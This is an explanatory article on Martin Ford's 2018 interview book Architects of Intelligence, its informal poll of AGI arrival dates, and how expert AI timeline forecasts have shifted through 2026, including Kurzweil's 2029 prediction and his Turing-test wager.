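# Martin Ford's Architects of Intelligence (2018): what leading AI researchers said about human-level AI and its dangers, and what they say now

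## The book, the people interviewed and how the interviews were made

Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* is a book of interviews with 23 prominent people in artificial intelligence (AI). Packt, a British publisher of technical books, released it in November 2018 with the subtitle "The truth about AI from the people building it". Ford asked everyone about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human thinking abilities, and about the dangers that might come with it. He also pressed each of them for a date when AGI might arrive. Several of the interviewees invented methods that current AI systems rely on, and a few have since publicly reversed their views on the danger. The book records what they were willing to say under their own names four years before the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

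### How Ford made the book

Ford was a writer on automation, not an AI researcher. He has a computer engineering degree from the University of Michigan and a business degree from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and he founded a software company in Silicon Valley. In his earlier books, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and *Rise of the Robots* (2015), he argued that machines would take over a large share of human work. The second won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business book of the year. He also had a commercial link to the subject as the consulting AI expert for a Societe Generale stock index that underlies a fund investing in AI and robotics. In 2018 he expected rising inequality and quite possibly unemployment for some groups of workers. He still writes mainly about jobs, but the timescale he discusses has changed. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (2026),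 an article for the magazine In These Times, he reported that many top experts think AGI might arrive within roughly five years.

Ben Renow-Clarke, an acquisitions editor at the book's publisher, Packt, proposed the interviews to Ford in late 2017. Ford arranged and conducted them between February and August 2018. Almost all lasted at least an hour, and some were much longer. Professional transcribers typed up the recordings, and Packt's team edited the text for clarity. Each interviewee could then revise the edited version and add to it.

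That last step makes the book more useful than most journalism for comparing people's views in 2018 with their views now, because the interviewees can't easily claim that they misspoke or were misquoted. But it also let them soften anything that looked rash in print, and readers can't see who changed what. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of people's public positions than of their private ones. *Book review*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the book for similar reasons, as a guide to how leading figures talk about AGI and what they can acceptably say in which circles. The reviewer points out that the topic is sensitive for people whose careers consist of making AI progress. Some caution shows in the book too, since most of the 18 people who gave Ford a date did so anonymously.

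The conversations were open-ended, and they usually began with the person's background and own research. Ford raised three subjects with everyone:

- what AI and robotics would do to jobs and the economy;
- the path to AGI, including the hurdles and the timing;
- the risks, both immediate and remote.

Under the second heading, he asked for the year by which interviewees thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that AGI would have been achieved (their "50 percent date").

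The risks Ford lists in his introduction include hacking, racial and gender bias in algorithms, and weapons that kill without a human decision. In July 2018, while he was still interviewing, more than 160 companies and 2,400 researchers, including some of his interviewees, pledged never to develop such weapons. The last risk he lists is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a very capable AI pursue what people want. Ford described it as "much more futuristic and speculative" than the rest and associated it with the "seemingly over-the-top" statements of the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He also remarked that the famous people then warning about AI (he named Musk, Henry Kissinger and Stephen Hawking) were not AI experts.

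This framing appeared in at least some of Ford's questions. He presented the subject to Bryan Johnson, the founder of a brain-interface company, as a concern of people like Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Johnson praised Bostrom's thoughtfulness and accused Musk of fearmongering. Questions put that way are partly about Musk, so some of the impatience in the 2018 answers may have been with him.

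### The 23 people

Ford grouped his interviewees, very roughly, by their attitude to deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI advances of the decade before the book. Deep learning uses artificial neural networks, software that loosely imitates the connections between brain cells. Such networks go back at least to the 1950s, but most researchers had dropped them by the end of the 1960s, partly because the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had criticized them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were among the few who kept working on them from the 1980s on. They were vindicated in 2012, when a team of Hinton's graduate students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The table follows Ford's grouping and gives the posts people held at the time.

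| Group | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Pioneers of deep learning | Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto, Google), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Yann LeCun (New York University, Facebook) |
| Other leaders in deep learning | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Jeff Dean (Google), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford, Google Cloud), Andrew Ng (Landing AI, Stanford) |
| Agnostics and critics | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Judea Pearl (UCLA), Gary Marcus (New York University), Joshua Tenenbaum (MIT), Barbara Grosz (Harvard), David Ferrucci (Elemental Cognition), Daphne Koller (Insitro), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI) |
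| Robots and machines that respond to emotion | Rodney Brooks (Rethink Robotics), Daniela Rus (MIT), Cynthia Breazeal (MIT), Rana el Kaliouby (Affectiva) |
| Others | Ray Kurzweil (Google), Nick Bostrom (Oxford), James Manyika (McKinsey Global Institute), Bryan Johnson (Kernel) |

Ford used "agnostics" to mean people who admired deep learning's achievements but regarded it as one tool among several. They expected further progress to need ideas from other parts of AI, such as explicit reasoning about probabilities or causes.

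Ford chose two of the 23 to cover particular subjects. He interviewed Manyika about the effect of AI on work, which Manyika's institute studies, and Bostrom so that the alignment problem would get "adequate and balanced coverage". Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had written *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on how machines far smarter than people might go wrong. Without him, Russell would have made most of the case for worry. The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer credits Bostrom and Russell with a major role in founding the field of AI safety. Two in 23 is a small share for a book whose third standing question was about risk.

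Ford conceded that any such list is subjective, but he was confident that most experts' lists would overlap substantially with his. The list leans heavily towards America and Google. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States, although more than half of those nineteen came from other countries. The exceptions were Hinton and Bengio in Canada and Hassabis and Bostrom in Britain. Seven worked or had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet. Nobody on the list worked in China, even though Ford asked about an AI race with China and counted the Chinese firms Baidu and Tencent among the big investors in deep learning. Six of the 23, about a quarter, were women, while a study Ford cited had found that women made up 12 percent of leading machine learning researchers.

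In hindsight, the most conspicuous gap is OpenAI. Ford interviewed no one there, though Bengio mentioned it in his interview as one of the laboratories doing interesting work. Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, after the book came out. Of today's leading AI companies, only Google is well represented. The book is a good sample of senior opinion in 2018, but it underrepresents the people who were about to commit themselves to making neural networks bigger.

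### The vocabulary, and AI as it stood in 2018

Ford supplied a short glossary for readers new to the field, and most of its terms still have the same meaning. In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from data, so nobody has to write out the rules. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. Each connection between artificial neurons has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one neuron affects the next. A photograph enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and the last layer produces an answer such as "dog".

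At first the network's answers are worthless. Training improves them using backpropagation, on which Hinton co-authored the seminal paper in 1986. Backpropagation starts from the error in the answer and works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If E is the error and w a weight, the new weight is w − η·∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w measures how fast the error changes as w increases and η is a small number that keeps each change small. After many examples, the network gets most of its answers right.

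Systems get their corrections from different sources. In supervised learning, people label the examples in advance ("dog", "no dog"). Ford estimated that this accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications in 2018, but the labelling took a great deal of work. In reinforcement learning, the system learns without labels, by trial and error from rewards, much as a dog learns to sit for treats. It needs an enormous number of attempts, so it worked best in games and simulations, where attempts are quick and easy to repeat.

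Unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns directly from raw data as a child does from its surroundings, was still mostly a hope. Axios reported in *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) that many of Ford's interviewees, who agreed on little else, named it as the most promising next step. Ng gave the example of a computer that had to see thousands of labelled coffee mugs to recognise one, whereas a child learns to do so without a parent pointing out thousands of them.

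The version of unsupervised learning that succeeded is now usually called self-supervised learning. The system sees only part of the data and learns by predicting the rest, so people don't need to label the right answers. A large language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict text, on a very large scale, and most leading AI systems since 2020 have developed from such models. Ford wrote that a breakthrough in unsupervised learning would be "an important waypoint on the road to human-level AI". Language models are arguably that breakthrough, although he specified that the learning should be efficient, and they are trained on vastly more text than any child hears.

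None of this was apparent when Ford did his interviews. He asked Bengio which projects were at the forefront of deep learning and suggested AlphaZero as the obvious one. AlphaZero came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Bengio pointed to similar research on software agents that learn by acting in virtual worlds. Ford's glossary lists several neural network designs but omits the transformer, which large language models are built on. Google researchers had introduced it in 2017, and OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, halfway through the interviews. So when people in the book discuss the limits of "current AI", they mean image classifiers, translation software and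 game-playing programs.

Ford used AGI as a synonym for human-level AI. He described it as "a true thinking machine", as something like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Mr. Data in *Star Trek*, and as a machine that would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. A program might pass the test and still be useless at most of what Mr. Data does, so two interviewees who gave the same year for AGI's arrival may have been imagining different machines. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for the news site Vox, noted that the experts disagreed on "even basic definitions" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2019).

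A superintelligence is a machine that exceeds the general intellectual ability of any human being. Ford thought that AGI, once achieved, would probably become superintelligent before long. Faster hardware might be enough, and the machine might also design a better version of itself, which could then design a still better one. A rapid jump from about human level to superintelligence is called a fast takeoff. Ford tied the alignment problem, which the book also calls the control problem, to this scenario, although a capable system with the wrong goal would be a problem even without a fast takeoff. The most severe dangers are existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.

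### How reviewers received it

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and they liked it because the researchers disagreed with one another. Evan Ackerman of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, called it a must-read because the disagreements showed the state of AI better than any summary could. Mind Matters' *What Are the “Architects of Intelligence” actually designing?* (2019) quotes the passage at length. James Flint, in *What AI wants*, groaned at first at a line-up of "the usual suspects" whom he had heard many times before. The second half won him over, where the doubters argue that deep learning cannot generalise from a handful of examples as people do. He finished the book convinced that AGI was much further off than many people claimed.

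The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Book Review* (2020), admired Ford as an interviewer but saw little value in his two closing questions. He compared asking when human-level AI would arrive to asking someone in the 18th century, just after the discovery of electricity, when the first microprocessor would be built. He also found it "a bit silly" to worry about a superintelligence escaping control, compared with worrying about deepfakes and invasions of privacy. Brooks, one of the interviewees, complained in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that the book's seemingly sober experts were "on average wildly optimistic" about how soon AGI would arrive.

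## The poll: eighteen guesses for the arrival of human-level AI

Eighteen of Ford's 23 interviewees named a year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and the average was 2099. Ford fairly called the poll "very informal", since he put one question, in conversation, to people he had chosen himself. But he printed every answer at the end of the book, so readers can check the average. Most of the group expected a long wait, though they disagreed widely about how long.

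### The question and the answers

Ford words the poll question differently in two places. In the introduction, he says he asked "What year do you think human-level AI might be achieved", followed by "with a 50 percent probability". In the results chapter, he says he asked for a best guess at a date when there would be "at least a 50 percent probability" that AGI "will have been achieved". The second version is clearer because it asks for the year by which AGI is as likely as not to exist. Someone who heard the first might have named the single most likely year, and the word "might" adds more uncertainty on top of the 50 percent. The wording probably also varied between interviews, since they were conversations.

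These are the answers:

| Year | Years from 2018 | Number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 (Ray Kurzweil) |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 (Rodney Brooks) |

Only Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford print their names beside their guesses, which were the earliest and the latest. The other 16 guesses are anonymous. Several interviewees discussed rough time ranges, but matching those ranges to the list would be guesswork. Nobody can tell from the list whether the pioneers of deep learning gave earlier dates than its critics, or which of the 16 people have since changed their minds.

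Five people declined to name a year, despite what Ford called his "best persuasive efforts". Many interviewees told him that the path to AGI was highly uncertain and that nobody knew how many hurdles remained. Ford also suspected another reason for the reluctance, telling The Verge that people who chose shorter time frames were "probably concerned about being held to it". If he was right, there was less pressure on people who gave late dates such as 2168, because they won't live to be proved wrong. Anonymity should have removed most of that pressure for the 16 who took it, though perhaps not for the five who gave no date.

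Four people expected AGI by 2040 and the other 14 expected it in 2068 or later, with no guesses in between. With only 18 answers, this gap could easily be chance, and the way people round their guesses probably widened it. It might also reflect a split between those who thought the field was nearly there and those who thought it was missing something fundamental. Ford told The Verge that his interviewees were divided over whether existing methods would be enough.

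The rounding is clear when the guesses are counted in years from 2018. Ten of the 18 are exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away. Three more are other multiples of ten, and another three are round calendar years (2040, 2080 and 2200). Only 2029 and 2036 are neither. Presumably the three people listed under 2118 said something like "a hundred years", which is a common way of saying that something won't happen in the speaker's lifetime, and probably not in their students' either. If so, the difference between 100 and 150 years is mostly a matter of how people talk, but it still affects the average, which would have been more than five years earlier if the two people who said 150 had said 100.

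### What an average of 50 percent dates means

The 18 waiting times add up to 1,465 years, and 1,465/18 is about 81.4, which gives Ford's mean of 2099. Other ways of averaging give somewhat earlier dates:

- The median, with nine guesses on either side, is 75 years, or 2093.
- The geometric mean is about 62 years, or 2080. It is the 18th root of all the waiting times multiplied together, so the step from 10 to 20 years counts as much as the step from 100 to 200. That suits guesses that get vaguer the further out they go.
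- The mean without Kurzweil and Brooks is about 2097. The two famous extremes nearly cancel out, so they aren't what makes the average late.

The five missing answers matter more than the two extremes. If all five had said 20 years, the mean of the 23 guesses would have been 2086, and if all had said 150, it would have been 2114. The median would have moved even more, to 2068 or 2118. Neither case brings the average near the 2030s, but the range shows that the mean of 2099 is not precise even to the decade. An average also can't include someone who thinks AGI will more likely than not never be built, because that person has no 50 percent date, and Ford's list has no row for "never".

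Journalists treated the average as firmer than this. The Verge reported that researchers guess there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2099, and told readers it was "a comfortable distance away". The magazine Luckbox repeated the average in *When Will Science Achieve AI*, as did a news digest from UPCEA (2018), an American association for continuing education. Axios instead contrasted the two named guesses, 11 years and 182 years, which shows the extent of the disagreement but indicates less clearly where most of the researchers stood.

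The Verge's line is also subtly wrong because the mean of several people's 50 percent dates is generally not the date by which the group as a whole gives AGI a 50 percent chance. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2020 and 2040, with 2030 as the 50 percent date, and another is sure it will arrive between 2150 and 2250, with 2200 as the 50 percent date. The mean is 2115. But the first expert gives AGI a 100 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and the second gives it zero, so their average probability reaches 50 percent 75 years before the mean date.

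Let F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) be the probabilities that n people give to AGI having arrived by year t. The group's 50 percent date is the year when their average, (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n, reaches ½. Ford instead asked each person only for the year when their own F reaches ½, and averaged those years. He would have needed more points on each person's curve to calculate the group's date.

A single 50 percent date also doesn't show how likely the experts thought an early arrival was, which is what a worried reader would most want to know. Someone with a 50 percent date of 2068 might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1 percent or at 20 percent. Those estimates imply very different levels of urgency for work on the alignment problem, but they look identical in Ford's list. For the same reason, AGI in 2028 wouldn't prove any single guess unreasonable. All 18 would have put the 50 percent mark too late, but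 they were forecasting the same event from much the same evidence, so their mistakes would hardly be independent.

Ford's loose definition of AGI is a more serious weakness, because there is good evidence that the choice of definition can shift answers by decades. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers that described the same achievement in two ways. They asked most of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined 50 percent date was 45 years away. They asked the rest the same question about every occupation, and the date was 122 years away. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close. Picturing Star Trek's Mr. Data instead of a very good chatbot might also add 77 years to a researcher's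 answer. Ford's 81 years is about halfway between the survey's two results.

### Whether other surveys pointed to 2040 or 2050

Ford wrote that his result was "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, most of which clustered between 2040 and 2050. He drew on *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research project AI Impacts has continued to update.

Three teams have run the surveys most useful for checking his remark. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. (Ford also interviewed Bostrom.) Grace and colleagues wrote in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did much the same in 2019. Grace,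 Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when they added more conferences and a journal.

| Survey and year of polling | People | What machines must be able to do | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
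| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Ford, 2018 | 18 | "Human-level AI", not defined further | 2093 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

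The dates for Müller and Bostrom and for Ford are medians of individual answers. The other teams asked each person for three points on a probability curve, fitted a curve to each person's points, and combined the curves. Only some people in the larger surveys were asked this question, including 1,714 in 2023.

By a simple count of surveys, Ford was right. The AI Impacts list has seven groups that answered the 50 percent question between 2009 and 2013. Using Müller and Bostrom's own figures for their four groups, six of the seven had medians from 2040 to 2050, and the other's was 2035. But the seven groups had only about 260 people in total, many of whom had come to conferences about AGI. AI Impacts warns that such people are likely to be unusually optimistic about AGI, since few would work on a project they thought hopeless. By the time Ford wrote, two newer and larger surveys pointed to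 later dates. These were the 2016 survey and a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which had medians of 2061 for 200 AI experts and 2065 for 101 roboticists. So in 2018 the best available figure for AI researchers was about 2060. Part of the shift from 2040 is due to the definition, because doing every task more cheaply than people is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

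Ford also compared his mean with other people's medians. In polls like these the mean is nearly always later than the median, because some people guess very distant dates and nobody can guess a date in the past. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. The members of the Greek association had a median of 2050 and a mean of 2097, almost the same as Ford's mean. Medians are the fairer comparison, and Ford's median of 2093 is more than 30 years later than the median for researchers generally. His group looks fairly ordinary if means are compared instead, but the other polls' means depend heavily on a few very late answers, since the online form allowed any year up to 5000. Ford was therefore right that his group was pessimistic, although he based this on a faulty comparison.

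The way Ford asked makes the result more surprising. He gave his interviewees a probability and asked for a year, but surveys can also give a year and ask for the probability. Asking for a year reliably produces earlier dates, although logically the choice shouldn't matter. In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent date was 17 years away when people were asked for a year and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities. On this evidence, Ford's interviewees would have implied even later dates if he had asked them for probabilities.

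Ford suggested age as the reason they were so pessimistic. He told The Verge that there was probably "a rough correlation" between being young and being optimistic, and that several of his interviewees were in their 70s and had lived through the field's ups and downs. Kurzweil, who made the only named early guess, doesn't fit this pattern, since he turned 70 in 2018. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted people's dates, but half of the respondents had been in the field for six years or less, so the survey is weak evidence about people who started in the 1970s. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 100 most cited authors, who were older than the average academic, gave a median date of 2050, compared with 2040 for the whole sample. This fits Ford's suggestion, but only 29 of the 100 replied.

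Müller and Bostrom report an earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI, which many prominent researchers attended. The organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent answered "never".

Geography may also be part of the explanation. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast of respondents with first degrees from North America gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 74 years, compared with 30 years for those with first degrees from Asia. Most of Ford's interviewees worked in the United States, and the median guess in his poll was 75 years away. Its closeness to the North American figure is partly luck, since many of them had grown up elsewhere. But the regional gap in the survey was larger than the gap between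 Ford's median and the survey's overall result, so including several researchers from Beijing could have produced quite a different median.

Other polls from 2018 produced very different forecasts depending on who was asked. At a conference on human-level AI in Prague, two companies working on AGI polled the participants. Nearly 40 percent expected AGI within five to ten years and another 28 percent within two decades, according to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018). AI Impacts lists a median of 2074 for a more academic survey of 164 people at three conferences, including the one in Prague. The American public's expectations were closer to those of the participants in the Prague poll. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe polled 2,000 adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and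 the median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028.

The 2019 survey offers a rare clue to how stable such answers are. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them with their earlier replies. As a group, these 49 had moved their 50 percent date for AGI from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years after three years of rapid progress. With so few people, the shift may well be noise, and Zhang and colleagues report that it isn't statistically significant. Researchers in 2019 were clearly more impressed by recent progress, since they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059. But this didn't carry over to their AGI forecasts. Ford conducted his interviews between the two surveys, and the late dates he collected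 are in line with their results.

### Forecasts since the book, up to late 2026

Researchers' 50 percent date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between 2022 and October 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the new ones held similar views, so the change wasn't a result of the wider sample. Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave a 10 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, information that Ford's single question couldn't capture. The 2047 date falls in a gap between the guesses of Ford's interviewees.

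Forecasters outside the field changed their estimates more. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the median date for the first general AI went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. When *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* came out in April 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one to ask experts for dates, while prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

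The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions), asked about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI much more carefully than Ford had. To qualify, a commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

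Those dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The overall 50 percent date is therefore the year by which 62.5 percent of the conditional probability has accumulated, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' median was 2050 and their 75 percent point was 2065, which puts that year around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast. Still, the 2026 panel came out remarkably close to the researchers of 2016.

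The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same round, it forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The evaluation group METR maintains this benchmark. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the round closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, found the same pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored a range of predictions against 18 months of actual progress. By his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a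 little too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too.

The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario of AI rapidly improving itself, is at the early end of the forecasts. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed the dates in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought them forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. In the 2016 survey, researchers with North American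 first degrees had put the automation of their own profession about 124 years away. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as most readings of Ford's "human-level AI", and the upper end of the range implies a 50 percent date earlier than any of his 18.

The main evidence for the jump was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, they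 project a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. A projection based on staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

This argument is far more explicit than anything behind Ford's list, and readers can check each step. But it comes from a handful of people who were already known for predicting early dates, and much of it depends on one uncertain estimate about one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. The authors say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

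The headlines have changed as much as the forecasts. In 2018, readers learned that AGI was 81 years away. In November 2026, Croxton's article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) appeared with a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Ford, who ended his results chapter by advising anyone who hoped to see a true thinking machine to "eat your vegetables", now reports much shorter estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

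## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and Rodney Brooks's 2200

The two named guesses in Ford's poll, Kurzweil's 2029 and Brooks's 2200, are 171 years apart. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, ran a team at Google that worked on getting computers to understand language. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Much of the gap comes from this difference in their work, since Kurzweil worked with text while Brooks built machines that have to move across floors and around furniture.

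### Kurzweil's doublings

In Packt Publishing's transcript, Kurzweil told Ford that his 1989 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* gave a range of about a decade either side of 2029, and that he settled on 2029 itself in 1999. (History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, quoting Wikipedia, gives his 1990 prediction as about 2020, which would fall within that range.) Stanford University held a conference about the 1999 prediction. By Kurzweil's account, the experts there expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, and about a quarter said it would never come.

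Kurzweil also told Ford that the consensus had since fallen to 20 or 30 years, and that he was only slightly more optimistic than his colleagues. Ford's own poll doesn't support this, since half of those who gave a date expected to wait 80 years or more. Kurzweil attributed such answers to "thinking linearly" and to the pessimism of engineers who imagine solving the whole problem alone, at their current pace.

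Kurzweil's favorite counterexample was the Human Genome Project. After seven years, the project had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics concluded that the job would take 700 years. Kurzweil thought it was almost done because the amount was doubling every year, and seven more doublings would take it past 100 percent. The project finished seven years later.

Kurzweil told Ford that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year. That makes 11 doublings between 2018 and 2029, or 2,048 times as much computation for the same money. The expanding.mind unofficial outline of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about 16 months, which would mean only about 300 times as much over the same period.

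Because this method assumes exponential growth, even a large error in Kurzweil's estimate would move his date relatively little. If he underestimated the computing that AGI needs by a factor of 1,000, yearly doubling would make up the difference in ten years, about the margin he allowed himself in 1989. Geneticists knew roughly how long the genome was, so they knew what 1 percent of it meant. The method is weaker for AGI because nobody in 2018 could say what percentage of it existed, or whether more computation would bring it closer at all.

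Ford pressed him on this, suggesting that machines still needed conceptual breakthroughs in learning and reasoning. Kurzweil replied that software improves exponentially too. He cited a study by President Obama's science advisers of a dozen classical engineering problems, which found that hardware had improved about a thousandfold over ten years and software by even more. But those software gains came from solving known problems faster, which is different from finding new ideas about how to reason.

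Kurzweil told Ford that a machine that understood language could learn about the world by reading, which is close to how large language models acquired their knowledge. He was mostly wrong about the mechanism. He expected AGI to come from a hierarchy of many small pattern-recognizing modules, modeled on the outer layer of the brain. He saw a shortage of labeled examples as the obstacle, since people could hardly annotate all of language with its meaning. Self-supervised learning got around that obstacle without his hierarchy.

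Kurzweil applied the same arithmetic less successfully to renewable energy. He said in the interview that it was five doublings, at two years each, from meeting all our energy needs, which points to 2028. Solar and wind power have grown quickly but are nowhere near that. Doubling trends seem to be much more reliable for predicting progress in information processing than in building power stations.

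### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's measure of success was the Turing test, provided the judges were demanding enough. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass it by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet, which was the Long Now Foundation's first long-term bet. Three judges each interview four candidates online, one computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate.

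Ford remarked that tricking someone for 15 minutes would be a gimmick. Kurzweil agreed, adding that even the hours-long test in the wager might be too short. He accepted that something intelligent, such as a whale, could fail the test, but claimed that nothing could pass a proper one without being intelligent.

He has been strict about this in practice. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor it was (Press and Appearances, *How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). He predicted a long period of dubious claims. Researchers at UC San Diego had a much better claim. They asked people to chat with a human and a machine and decide which was which. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent. Both models had been instructed to play a particular kind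 of person, and they did much worse without those instructions.

Those chats were far shorter than two hours, so they don't settle the bet. But GPT-4.5 is already an old model, and Kapor's side looks weak. Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

Winning wouldn't necessarily make Kurzweil right about AGI, because his standard for AGI has risen. In 2018 he treated a valid Turing test as proof of the full range of human intelligence. In 2024 he told Science Friday that AGI meant "basically a computer can do anything a human can do". According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a 2026 interview, he now dismisses the Turing test because passing it only requires matching an ordinary person, whereas AGI requires expertise in thousands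 of fields and the ability to combine them. A forecaster anxious to claim a win would not raise his standard just before the deadline, but the change also makes the forecast harder to score, and the newest definition leaves out physical work.

TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes Kurzweil as saying on a podcast in January 2026, "I still predict 2029". He thought that people wouldn't be convinced in 2026, but might be in 2027 or 2028. He had told Ford that a growing group considered him too conservative, and that group now includes Lifland and colleagues.

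### Merging as an answer to danger

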